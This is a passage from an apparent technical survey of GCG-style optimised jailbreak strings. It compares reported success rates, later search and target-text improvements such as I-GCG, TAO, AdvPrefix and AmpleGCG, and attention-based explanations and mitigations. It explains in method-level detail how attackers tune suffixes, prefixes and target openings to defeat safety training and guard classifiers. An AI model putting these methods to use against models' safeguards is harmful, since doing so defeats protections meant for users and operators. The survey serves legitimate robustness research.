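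The exact-text test removes the doubt about judges, but it measures how precisely the search can control a model's output rather than whether it can jailbreak the model. The optimised string is the whole user message, with no request alongside it, and the target is the complete text instead of an opening. Zou and colleagues ran a separate search for each of 100 texts in this test. For the universal test, they tuned one string on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones.

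| Model | Method | Exact texts | 25 requests used in the search | 100 new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 88% | 100% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 25% | 96% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 57% | 88% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 3% | 36% | 35% |

One passage in the paper gives GCG's success rate at producing exact texts on Llama-2 as 55%. PEZ and GBDA, which are based on continuous values, produced no exact texts and succeeded on at most 6% of new requests, although they optimised 16 strings at once and kept the best.

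Against Vicuna, AutoPrompt's universal string did as well on new requests as GCG's. Vicuna was easy to push into agreeing, so AutoPrompt's older search was good enough when the target was an affirmative opening. Searching all positions mattered for the harder tasks of reproducing exact texts and overcoming Llama-2's stronger resistance.

The universal string also did better on Llama-2 than separate strings for each request, which succeeded on 56% of requests. This is surprising, because a universal string has to work on many requests instead of one. The universal search used much more computing, and adding gradients from several requests may cancel some of their noise. The two tests also used different sets of requests, so the difference may not be entirely due to the method.

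The results for new requests probably overstate how general the strings are. When a set contains many similar requests, some of the new ones are likely to resemble those used in the search. Earlier researchers had selected 50 AdvBench requests to remove duplicates and near-duplicates, and Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used that selection in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*.

The multi-model strings also worked on some commercial chatbots. Zou and colleagues shared their preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publication, and then released the code. They justified the release on their project page by arguing that the techniques were simple and that any dedicated team would eventually have discovered them.

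### Later tests of the original method

These results are from 2023, and far more capable models have since replaced Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Researchers still use the two models for comparison, so readers can check how closely later results match the original figures.

Eddoubi and colleagues ran GCG on 100 random AdvBench requests and had GPT-4 judge the replies. The suffixes' success rate varied widely across five open models of about the same size: 94% for Mistral, 91% for a later version of Vicuna-7B, 45% for Qwen2.5, 40% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 11% for DeepSeek's chat model.

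Nguyen and colleagues used half as many steps and compared three judges. The first was a search for refusal phrases, the usual way to score GCG. The list in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), which follows Zou and colleagues' practice, has 29 entries. One is "illegal", so a reply that complies but uses that word counts as a failure. The second judge was a language model following the scoring rules in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024), which reward specific and convincing answers. Souly and colleagues found that common scoring methods greatly overstated success compared with human judgment, partly because jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse. The third judge was a classifier trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers.

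On Vicuna, GCG's success rate was 90% when judged by refusal phrases, 36% when judged by the classifier and 34% when judged by the StrongREJECT rules. Vicuna's answers met the StrongREJECT rules for 24% of the requests even without an attack, so GCG's strings added only ten percentage points. On Llama-2, the strings raised the rate under the same rules from 0% to 18%.

Some reported success rates are low for reasons other than a stricter judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested GCG on, by their count, 520 AdvBench requests, and one researcher labelled every reply. The attack succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat and 5.0% to Llama-3-8B. Eight automatic judges, including a search for refusal phrases, gave rates between 1.9% and 7.7% on the same replies. Since all these rates are far below the original 56%, most of the gap must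 come from other parts of the set-up, such as the search settings or the way the model generated its replies.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* that GCG succeeds less often on larger models. With GPT-4o as the judge, GCG succeeded on 62.6% of AdvBench requests for Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, and 4.0% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with 20 billion.

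| Test | Judge | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, separate strings | Reasonable attempt to comply | 99% | 56% | |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | GPT-4 | 91% | 40% | Qwen2.5-7B: 45% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Refusal phrases | 90% | 34% | Qwen3-8B: 74% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Trained classifier | 36% | 4% | Qwen3-8B: 24% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | StrongREJECT rules | 34% | 18% | Qwen3-8B: 28% |
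| Wan and colleagues | One researcher | | 4.2% | Llama-3-8B: 5.0% |
| Tan and colleagues | GPT-4o | | | GPT-OSS-20B: 4.0% |

Model size is only one possible reason for Tan and colleagues' result. Their three models came from different developers, who trained them differently. GPT-OSS-20B also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so an opening that agrees to the request may be a poor target for it. Tan and colleagues also tested only 100 candidates per step for 200 steps, or 20,000 in all, which is less than a tenth of the original number. The 4.0% therefore comes from a small search, and a longer one might find more strings that work.

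## How later methods changed the search

Many later methods keep most of GCG and change one or two parts. Some choose swaps differently or test them with less computation. Others change the target text, avoid using gradients, or train a model on the results of earlier searches. Still others look for fluent strings that pass text filters. Several methods change more than one part at once, so one cannot tell from the overall success rate which change helped. In two studies that tested the parts separately, changing the target raised success rates more than changing the search.

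### Choosing which tokens to swap

GCG changes only one token per step, even if many of its candidates lower the loss. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced I-GCG, which can change several. I-GCG sorts the tested candidates by loss, takes the best seven and merges them one after another. In the earlier example with candidates P, Q, R and S, GCG kept only R. I-GCG would also test R with Q, then Q with S (which replaces R because both belong in position 4), and finally Q, S and P together. It keeps whichever string has the lowest loss. I-GCG has to test the merged strings because swaps that help separately may not help together, but this adds only a few tests per step.

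This change alone raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 54% to 72% and cut the average number of steps from 510 to 418. I-GCG has two other parts. Starting each search from a string that had worked on an easier request raised the success rate to 68% and cut the average to 64 steps. Adding to the target a statement in which the model calls its own output harmful raised the success rate to 82% but took 955 steps on average. All three parts together gave a 100% success rate in an average of 55 steps. Finding the starting string takes a separate search, but one search can serve many requests.

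Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, changed the gradient that GCG uses for its shortlist. Their method, MAC, keeps a running average:

new average = μ × old average + (1 − μ) × current gradient

With μ = 0, MAC is plain GCG, and with μ = 0.6, the current gradient has 40% of the weight in the average. A single gradient is noisy, so a token that looks promising over several steps is more likely to be useful. Averaging helps most in the search for a universal string, because MAC works through the requests in turn and would otherwise base each shortlist on a single request.

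On Vicuna-7B, momentum raised the average success rate of universal strings from 38.1% to 48.6%, with success judged by the absence of refusal phrases. Zhang and Wei ran the search five times with momentum and five times without, tuning each string on 20 requests and testing it on 100 that included those 20. The standard deviation across the runs with momentum was 15 percentage points, larger than the gain. With a separate string for each request, the rate rose only from 75% to 76%.

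Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, addressed a weakness of HotFlip's estimate, which favours tokens with distant embeddings. If d is the move from the current embedding to a new one and g is the gradient, TAO first ranks tokens by direction alone:

cosine = −(g · d) / (|g| × |d|)

A cosine of 1 means that the move points exactly in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. TAO keeps the best-aligned tokens and then samples from them, favouring those with a larger predicted drop in loss. In the earlier HotFlip example, the estimate ranked A first although A would have raised the loss. The cosines are 0.95 for A, 0.99 for B and 0.95 for C, so TAO's first step ranks the best choice, B, highest.

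When Xu and colleagues changed only this part of GCG, its success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 55% to 65%, and the average number of steps fell from 702 to 620. The same change raised I-GCG's success rate from 65% to 75%. All the rates in these tests are multiples of 5%, which is consistent with a sample of 20 requests, so each gain may be two more successful requests.

*Mask-GCG* (Mu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) removes tokens that contribute little to the attack. It gives every position an adjustable value between 0 and 1 and multiplies the token's embedding by that value. A penalty in the loss pushes the value down unless the token helps the attack. The search deletes tokens with low values and restores them if the loss rises. On average across Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Vicuna-7B, the attack took 16.8% less time. The success rate stayed at 77% for 20-token strings and fell from 81%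 to 78% for 30-token strings.

Mask-GCG pruned less than one token on average from a 20-token string, so most of the tokens contributed to the attack, and the shorter string can explain little of the time saved. Mask-GCG also changes important positions more often, which may help it find a working string in fewer steps.

A more recent method, introduced in *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026), runs many short searches and continues only the promising ones. This suits GCG because GCG's results depend heavily on the starting string.

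### Screening candidates with a small model

GCG spends most of its computing time running the attacked model on hundreds of candidates per step. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used a much smaller model, GPT-2, to reject most of the candidates first, a method called probe sampling.

At each step, GPT-2 computes the loss of every candidate, while the attacked model computes it for a small random sample, the probe set. The search then compares how the two models rank the candidates in the probe set. If the set has k candidates and d_i is the difference between the two ranks of candidate i, the agreement score is

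α = 1 − 3(d_1² + … + d_k²) / (k(k² − 1))

The agreement score α is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for exactly opposite rankings, and about 0.5 for unrelated rankings. The search then takes the (1 − α)B/R candidates that GPT-2 ranked best and tests them on the attacked model, where B is the number of candidates and R is a fixed divisor. With B = 512, R = 8 and α = 0.75, it tests 16 candidates plus the probe set. When the models disagree more, the search keeps more candidates. Zhao and colleagues remeasured agreement at every step because it can change considerably as the string changes.

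On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the time per step fell from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds, a 3.5-fold speedup, and the success rate rose from 69% to 81%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the extra randomness helped the greedy search. With Flan-T5 as the small model instead, the success rate fell to 57%.

The paper's headline speedup of 5.6 times comes from combining probe sampling with simulated annealing, a search rule that sometimes accepts a worse string, but less often as the search goes on. Annealing alone made GCG 3.4 times faster, so adding probe sampling reduced the time per step by a further factor of about 1.7.

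### Changing the target text

A faster search helps only if a lower loss leads to more harmful answers. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) hand-labelled 800 replies to GCG attacks on four open chat models. They counted a reply as a success only if it was complete, on topic and realistic, and about 90% of the attacks failed by this standard. Strings with a lower loss produced fewer refusals but more replies that were sarcastic or that agreed and then gave no content. The failure rate stayed high even when the researchers wrote the target opening into the reply themselves, which brings the loss to zero.

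The standard target was also unnecessarily hard for Llama-3 to produce, because it began with "Sure" and Llama-3 usually begins its replies with "Here". Removing "Sure" from the target lowered the final loss and raised the success rate.

AdvPrefix chooses target openings separately for each request and model. Language models without safety training write the candidate openings. The attacker then measures how often the attacked model continues each opening with a complete harmful answer, and how likely the opening already is before the search begins. Longer openings tend to do better on the first measure and worse on the second, so the method balances the two in a single score. It can also aim for several openings at once by minimising

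L = −log(p_1 + p_2 + … + p_m)

where each p is the probability of one opening. If two suitable openings have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3, the loss is 0.69. For the first opening alone it would be 1.61, although the model is just as likely to begin in a way that suits the attacker.

Zhu and colleagues left the search itself unchanged and gave both targets 1,000 steps. The table compares the standard target with a single AdvPrefix opening:

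| Model | 20-token suffix, standard target | 20-token suffix, AdvPrefix | Whole 40-token message, standard target | Whole 40-token message, AdvPrefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13% | 24% | 42% | 73% |
| Llama-3-8B | 13% | 55% | 14% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 45% | 47% | 59% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11% | 42% | 7% | 51% |

The best-known result, the rise from 14% to 80% on Llama-3, comes from a search that generated the user's entire message. That message did not include the original request, and only the target opening indicated the topic. When the request was kept, the rate rose from 13% to 55% with a 20-token suffix, and from 16% to 70% with 40 tokens and several target openings.

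The same model judge helped choose the openings and scored the results, which could favour AdvPrefix, but scores from three other judges also improved. Zhu and colleagues add that none of the replies contained materially harmful information that was not already on the internet.

A string can also fail despite a low loss if the target's first token remains unlikely. *AmpleGCG* (Liao and Sun, 2024) found that many failed strings had made most of the target very likely but not its first token, so the model began with a refusal and continued refusing. *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning* (Wang and Qi, 2025) gave more weight to the target tokens with the highest loss. Its method, ATLA, raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 66% to 99.5%. ATLA also changed the wording of the target and penalised the word "I", which appears in most refusals, so the new weights explain only part of the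 gain.

TAO introduced a new loss as well as a new way of ranking tokens. The loss first penalises refusals that follow the target opening. Once the model produces the opening, the loss penalises harmless continuations. Replacing I-GCG's longer target with the refusal penalty raised TAO's success rate from 65% to 100% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a larger gain than the new ranking gave. The second penalty only reduced the average number of steps from 261 to 243.

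When Xu and colleagues put I-GCG's statement of harmfulness back into the target, TAO's rate fell to 65%. They argue that making a model call its own output harmful conflicts with its safety training. Jia and colleagues had found that the same kind of statement raised GCG's rate from 54% to 82%, so whether the statement helps seems to depend on the rest of the method.

These difficulties mostly affect attacks on a main model, where the loss covers only the start of a long reply. If a classifier gives its verdict as a single token, the loss on that token directly measures what the attacker wants.

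### Searching without gradients

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) used random search, which needs the model's output probabilities but no gradients. The search makes random changes to the string and keeps a change if it makes a chosen opening word of the model's reply more likely.

With GPT-4 as the judge, the researchers reported success on all 50 test requests against models including Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o. They also succeeded on every request to R2D2, which its developers had trained to resist GCG. The best earlier success rate on R2D2 was 61%, but that figure comes from different requests, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

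These attacks combined random search with a handwritten prompt, and often started the search from a string that had worked on an easier request. The prompt alone reached a 100% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The results therefore show that an attacker can succeed without gradients, but they don't measure how random search compares with GCG under the same conditions. The researchers could not run the search on Anthropic's Claude models, which did not return output probabilities, so they used other methods.

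### Training a model to write the strings

GCG tests hundreds of thousands of strings and returns only one. Liao and Sun kept all of them and tried each on the attacked model. For 30 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, the string with the lowest loss worked on 20% of the requests, but at least one tested string worked on 77%. Each successful request had more than 12,000 working strings on average.

AmpleGCG is a language model that receives a harmful request and writes suffixes for it. It was trained on successful suffixes from GCG searches, covering 318 requests. It can write 200 suffixes for a new request in about four seconds, and it can find working suffixes that GCG never tested.

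At least one of AmpleGCG's 200 suffixes worked for 99% of 100 new requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Only about 11 of the 200 worked for each request, so this figure is not comparable with the success rate of a single string. Liao and Sun also kept 257 strings from one universal GCG search and tried them all on the same requests. At least one worked for 94% of the requests, compared with 99% for 257 AmpleGCG suffixes, so most of the gain in success came from making more attempts.

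AmpleGCG's larger advantage was speed. It generated 257 suffixes for each of the 100 requests in seven minutes total, while the universal search took six hours and separate GCG searches for each request took 122 hours. The seven minutes do not include building the training set, for which Liao and Sun ran separate searches on 445 requests. At the speed of the 122-hour run, those searches would take more than 500 hours on Llama-2 alone, but an attacker has to run them only once.

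### Attacks on diffusion language models

GCG's loss relies on the model generating text from left to right, since the probability of the target is then a simple product of token probabilities. A diffusion language model starts with a reply made of blanks and fills in many positions at once over several rounds. *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (Neyroud and Corley, 2026) tested the method on LLaDA, an open diffusion language model.

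Researchers estimated LLaDA's loss by hiding random parts of the text and measuring how well the model restored them. LLaDA's developers recommend averaging 128 such samples. Each sample requires a run of the model, so testing a single candidate can take as much computation as testing 128 candidates in ordinary GCG.

Neyroud and Corley compared three attacks on 50 requests that LLaDA's base version had refused. Two added a 20-token suffix, one starting from random tokens and the other from a string optimised on Qwen, an ordinary language model. Both mostly failed and often produced repetitive or meaningless output. The third, which they call a prefix attack, replaced a few tokens of the request itself and worked much better. Unlike a noise prefix, it changes the request's wording and sometimes its meaning.

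The loss predicted success poorly. In a published list of ten edited versions of one request, the only one that produced a harmful answer had the third-highest loss. The loss also changed sharply from one edit to the next.

These results are weak evidence that diffusion models resist optimised suffixes. The random-start search tested 32 candidates per step for 60 steps, or 1,920 in total, less than 1% of the 256,000 in the original GCG set-up. The prefix attack also had an advantage because it checked the actual reply to every candidate, while the suffix attacks checked only candidates with promising losses. However, the base version was not fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the attacks almost always failed against the version that was.

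*Where to Start Alignment?* (2025) had already adapted GCG to the diffusion model LLaDA, after finding the original method inefficient there, when Neyroud and Corley described GCG on diffusion models as unexplored. The adapted version can set target phrases for several chosen positions in the reply, and it works through the suffix one position at a time.

### Comparing the claims

The papers disagree widely about how well plain GCG works, which makes their improvements hard to compare. The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with separate strings for each request:

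| Method | Plain GCG | New method | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG | 54% | 100% | Refusal phrases, GPT-3.5, then people |
| ATLA | 66% | 99.5% | Refusal phrases and a toxicity classifier, with people for unclear cases |
| Probe sampling | 69% | 81% | Refusal phrases |
| Mask-GCG, 20 tokens | 58% | 68% | Refusal phrases |
| AdvPrefix, 20 tokens | 13% | 24% | Strict model judge |

GCG's attack success rate varies by 56 percentage points, which is more than any later method's gain over it. The later methods also did worse when other researchers tested them. Probe sampling reached 81% in its own paper but 56% in Jia and colleagues' comparison, two points above GCG. AmpleGCG reached 99% with 200 attempts in its own paper but 28% in the same comparison.

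Some comparisons may not include new tests of the older methods. Xu and colleagues' main table gives the same rates as Jia and colleagues' table for GCG, MAC, probe sampling and several other methods, even though the two papers used different model judges. So the later figures probably come from the earlier tests.

Few of the papers compare methods at equal compute. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) compares GCG, I-GCG and AdvPrefix using 300 steps each and the same judge, which is fairer than combining results from separate papers. But the amount of work in a step can vary between methods. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a step took 5.7 seconds with I-GCG and between 6.1 and 7.1 seconds with TAO. From the same starting string, TAO succeeded on 92% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat in an average of 305 steps, and I-GCG succeeded on 68% in an average of 604. At those speeds, TAO would take 31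 to 36 minutes and I-GCG 57, so TAO keeps its advantage despite its slower steps.

Zhao and colleagues counted arithmetic operations as well as time. Probe sampling cut the operations per step on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 202 trillion to 41 trillion, so the speedup did not come only from faster hardware or code. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives less credit for successes that take more steps. This lowered GCG's scores by 7.0 to 8.7 percentage points across three model families but left the scores of PAP, a one-step attack, unchanged. A separate 2026 study compared 33 methods at equal compute.

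Most of the gains were measured on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, all released in 2023. AdvPrefix found that Llama-2 mostly refused outright, while the newer Gemma-2 usually agreed and then gave a useless answer. A method that only prevents refusals would therefore look better on Llama-2. Xu and colleagues also tested several newer models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. When Qwen3-8B answered directly, TAO needed 30 steps on average and I-GCG needed 49. When it reasoned first, TAO needed 79 and I-GCG needed 92.

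## What an optimised string does inside a model, before or after the request

GCG and its successors pick tokens for their effect on a model's output, so a successful search doesn't explain how the string works. Researchers have looked for an explanation in attention, the part of a language model that passes information between tokens. Their experiments support a fairly consistent explanation of suffixes, but it fits prefixes less well.

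### How attention works

Each layer of a language model adjusts every token's vector, the list of numbers that starts as its embedding, in two ways. One uses only the token's own vector. The other, attention, adds information from the vectors of other tokens. To update a token, attention gives each token it can draw on a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights adding up to 1. It then multiplies a transformed copy of each vector by its weight and adds the results. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different weights.

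Most chat models work from left to right, so each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones. The chat template adds tokens after the user's message, and the model computes the first token of its reply from the vector of the last template token. Anything in the prompt that affects the first token has to reach that vector. For later tokens, the model can also attend to the prompt directly.

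### Cutting the flow from the suffix

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, tested which of these routes a suffix needs. They took 1,200 suffixes from 300 GCG runs on Gemma 2 2B, including strings from intermediate steps, and combined them with 741 harmful requests to make nearly 900,000 prompts. They scored the replies with a classifier trained for the StrongREJECT benchmark.

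The researchers then took 1,000 successful prompts and, in every layer, blocked one later part of the text at a time from attending to the suffix. The attack almost always failed when they blocked the template tokens, but only occasionally when they blocked parts of the reply, such as its affirmative opening.

The suffix does more than make the model start with an agreeing word such as "Sure". To test this, Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote the agreeing opening into the reply themselves and blocked the template tokens again. For most suffixes, more than 60% of the attacks still failed.

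They also ran the test in reverse, using 300 pairs of prompts with the same request, one successful and one not. They copied the attention output at the template tokens, in all layers, from the successful prompt into the failed one. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. Copying the first few tokens of the reply as well helped only slightly more. This is good evidence that the attack takes effect at the template tokens, but weaker evidence about the suffix itself, because the copied output also contains information from the request and the rest of the prompt.

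### The dominance score

To measure how much a suffix contributes at this point, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. In a given layer, let y_i be the vector that token i contributes to the last template token through attention, added up over all heads. Let Y be the sum of these contributions from all tokens. The dominance of a group of tokens T, such as the suffix, is

D(T) = (sum of y_i for all i in T) · Y / |Y|²

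where |Y| is the length of Y. The score is the group's share of the total contribution, counting only the part that points in the same direction as the total. The scores of all the tokens add up to 1, although a group that pulls in the opposite direction has a negative score.

In an invented example with vectors of two numbers, the suffix accounts for 65% of the total:

| Source | Contribution | Dot product with Y | Dominance |
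|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix | (3.0, 0.5) | 13 | 0.65 |
| Request | (0.5, 0.5) | 3 | 0.15 |
| Template | (0.5, 1.0) | 4 | 0.20 |
| Total, Y | (4.0, 2.0) | 20 | 1.00 |

Attention weights alone would be less informative, because a token can have a large weight and still add little if its transformed vector is short or points in another direction.

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with random words, irrelevant facts, style instructions, and insistent demands that the model begin with a greeting or with agreement. They averaged the dominance score over the upper half of the layers for 30 harmful requests. The GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as the other kinds of text, including the demands for agreement, which are a handwritten jailbreak. In successful attacks, the request contributed very little. In one example, the request's influence began to fade after layer 7, and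 the suffix dominated after layer 15.

Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to have higher dominance scores. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance in layer 20 and the share of requests on which the suffix worked was 0.55. For 100 suffixes on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation was 0.62 in the best layer. The relationship persisted when the researchers measured dominance only on prompts that the model refused, so it was not just a by-product of successful attacks. But a correlation of 0.55 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in rank, so other properties must matter too.

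A further experiment suggests that attention helps cause this generality. Ben-Tov and colleagues changed GCG's loss to reward attention from the template tokens to the suffix, while still tuning each suffix on a single request. The average share of requests on which a suffix worked rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2 2B and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen2.5-1.5B it rose only from 35.1% to 38.6%, a gain not much larger than the uncertainty in either figure.

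### Attention to the request and changes in meaning

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured how much attention stayed on the request during an attack. For each attention head, they divided the request's attention during the attack by its attention without any added text. They ran GCG with 60-token suffixes on 100 requests to four chat models, and the ratio fell on all four. On Gemma 2 9B, the median fell from about 0.8 at the start to 0.3 at the end. The ratio probably started below 1 because a head's attention weights add up to 1, so any added text takes some attention from the request. The further fall came from optimising the suffix.

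*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) studied what the suffix makes the model represent, which attention weights and dominance scores do not identify. It used 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts, such as honesty and deception, and language models wrote 1,000 stories for each side of a pair. Subtracting a chat model's average activations on one set of stories from its average on the other gave a direction for that pair. GCG suffixes moved the activations at the last template token towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) had studied a single "refusal direction", using one suffix on one small model.

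Scherbakov and colleagues then pushed each model's internal values back along the directions that had shifted most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.53 to 0.08 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.34 to 0.20 for Llama-3.1-8B. Pushing along random directions lowered the scores to 0.38 and 0.33, so disturbing the model in any direction accounts for some of the effect on Qwen3. The models refused at most 0.6% of harmless requests on safety grounds during this treatment. The concept names describe the change only approximately, because a shift along one direction can come from a related concept.

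### Weakening the suffix's influence

Ben-Tov and colleagues used their account to build a mitigation that needs no further training. The model's operator usually doesn't know which tokens belong to an attack, so the method takes all connections from the user's tokens to the template tokens, and multiplies the contributions of the 1% with the largest attention weights by 0.1.

The researchers tested the mitigation on 1,500 GCG prompts for each model, chosen so that 60% succeeded without it. To measure any loss of usefulness, they used AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

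| Model | GCG success, before → after | AlpacaEval wins, before → after | MMLU accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

Attack success fell by more than half on every model, while the usefulness scores fell by about two percentage points or less. But the suffixes came from searches on the unmodified models, so these figures do not measure resistance to an adaptive attack. An attacker who knew about the mitigation could include it in the search and look for strings that spread their influence over more connections.

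Hu and colleagues proposed a different change, called attention sharpening. It divides the raw attention scores for the prompt by a number below 1 before the softmax turns them into weights. This makes large weights larger and small ones smaller, without changing the total attention on the prompt. The test prompts came from GCG and three other methods, and all had succeeded against the undefended models. With sharpening, 51% still succeeded on average, from 28% on Gemma 2 9B to 75% on Mistral-7B. The average AlpacaEval win rate fell from 83.2% to 80.7%.

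Ben-Tov and colleagues' defence weakens the strongest connections, while sharpening strengthens them. Hu and colleagues suggest that sharpening can work by concentrating attention on the request, so that the model may recognise the harm and refuse, or on the attack text, so that the model may lose track of the request and answer something else. A lower attack success rate therefore does not by itself confirm that the defence restored attention to the request.

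### What a prefix can do that a suffix cannot

In a left-to-right model, each token's vectors depend only on that token and the text before it. A suffix comes after the request, so its vectors can contain information about the request but can't change the request's own vectors. A prefix's vectors are the same whatever request follows, but every token of the request can draw on them, so a prefix can change how the model represents the request. Strings in either position can influence the template tokens that come after them.

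This asymmetry disappears in models such as BERT, which process text in both directions. Every token can draw on every other token, so the string and the request can affect each other's vectors whichever comes first. Placement can still make a difference because the model also uses each token's position. Llama Guard processes text only from left to right, so results may not carry over between it and classifiers built on BERT.

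In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that GCG changed a left-to-right classifier's verdict much more often when the added tokens came later in the text. They had trained Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, to sort film reviews as positive or negative using the last token's vector. Adding ten GCG-optimised tokens changed the verdict for 97% of reviews when the tokens were at the end, 58% when they were nine-tenths of the way through, and 26% when they were at the start. He and colleagues argue that earlier tokens have less effect because they can influence the final vector only through attention.

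Two features of the test may exaggerate the disadvantage of prefixes. With a suffix, the attacker chose the last token and so had unusually direct control over the vector that determined the verdict. An attacker would not have this advantage against a classifier that places template tokens after the user's text. The search was also short, with ten rounds of 128 candidates each, and a longer one might have found more prefixes that work.

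### Prefixes and suffixes on chat models

The results for chat models are more mixed. Eddoubi and colleagues optimised prefixes for the same 100 requests and five models on which they had tested suffixes. They tested each string in the position for which they had optimised it, then counted how many requests succeeded in at least one of the two positions.

| Model | Tuned as prefix, used as prefix | Tuned as prefix, either position | Tuned as suffix, used as suffix | Tuned as suffix, either position |
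|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

Prefixes did better than suffixes on Qwen2.5 and worse on Mistral, so neither position is best for every model. The differences on DeepSeek and Llama-2 are small enough to be due to chance, given 100 requests and the variation between GCG runs.

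On Vicuna, moving the failed prefixes to the end of the request raised the success rate from 83% to 99%, which shows that a string can work in a position it wasn't optimised for. The gain doesn't measure how much better one position is, because trying both gives the attacker two attempts and Vicuna sometimes answers harmful requests even without an attack. Still, a safety test that tries only one position can miss attacks that would succeed in the other.

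*SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also tested positions inside the request. For 50 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, it ran a short search with five tokens at every possible position. The end of the request never gave the lowest loss. However, each request offers many positions, so the end would rarely come first even if all were equally good. With 15 such positions, it would come first for only about three requests in 50, and there would be roughly a 3% chance that it never did.

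Spreading 20 tokens over several positions raised GCG's average success rate on six models from 66.7% to 80.0%. The gains were 20 to 28 percentage points on the three Llama models and 6 on Vicuna, with no change on Mistral or Qwen2.5. Tokens inserted inside a request, unlike a prefix or suffix, break up its wording, which may by itself make the request harder for the model to recognise as harmful.

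### Whether the account of suffixes applies to prefixes

Eddoubi and colleagues also measured attention during successful attacks. With suffixes, later layers attended more to the optimised string, as Ben-Tov and colleagues' account would predict. With prefixes, most layers of Llama-2 attended more to the request, even though the attacks succeeded, and the other four models showed the same trend. Earlier layers attended more to the prefix than later ones did, but this did not explain every case.

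This finding conflicts with the account of suffixes less directly than it may seem. Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention from the tokens of the target opening, which belong to the reply. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that blocking the flow from a suffix to those tokens seldom stopped an attack, and that the flow to the template tokens mattered much more. A prefix might also strongly influence the template tokens, and Eddoubi and colleagues' measurement would not have shown it.

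A prefix might also work indirectly. It could change the vectors of the request's tokens in early layers, and the template tokens could then draw on those altered vectors in later layers. Attention would appear to stay on the request, although the information there had changed. The greater attention to prefixes in earlier layers is consistent with this idea but does not prove it. A direct test would block the flow of information from the prefix to the request and, separately, to the template tokens. Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention without blocking it, so their results cannot distinguish between the two routes.

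Other evidence suggests that text before a request can draw attention away from it. Hu and colleagues studied many-shot jailbreaking, which puts example conversations before the request. They replaced parts of the added text with the placeholder "x" and restored them in stages. As they restored more of the text, the attack succeeded more often and the request received less attention. But these conversations are readable, not noise, so a short optimised prefix may work differently.

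Jeong and colleagues' results also support part of the attention account. The loss tended to be lower at positions where the template tokens attended more to the inserted tokens. For most requests, the positions that received the most attention before the search also received the most after it. Attention therefore depends on where the tokens are as well as on which tokens the search chooses.

Ben-Tov et al. and Eddoubi et al. studied chat models, not safety classifiers. A left-to-right guard model such as Llama Guard has a similar structure, with template tokens between the user's text and the verdict, so a string could plausibly influence it in the same way.

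## Why some strings transfer to other requests and models

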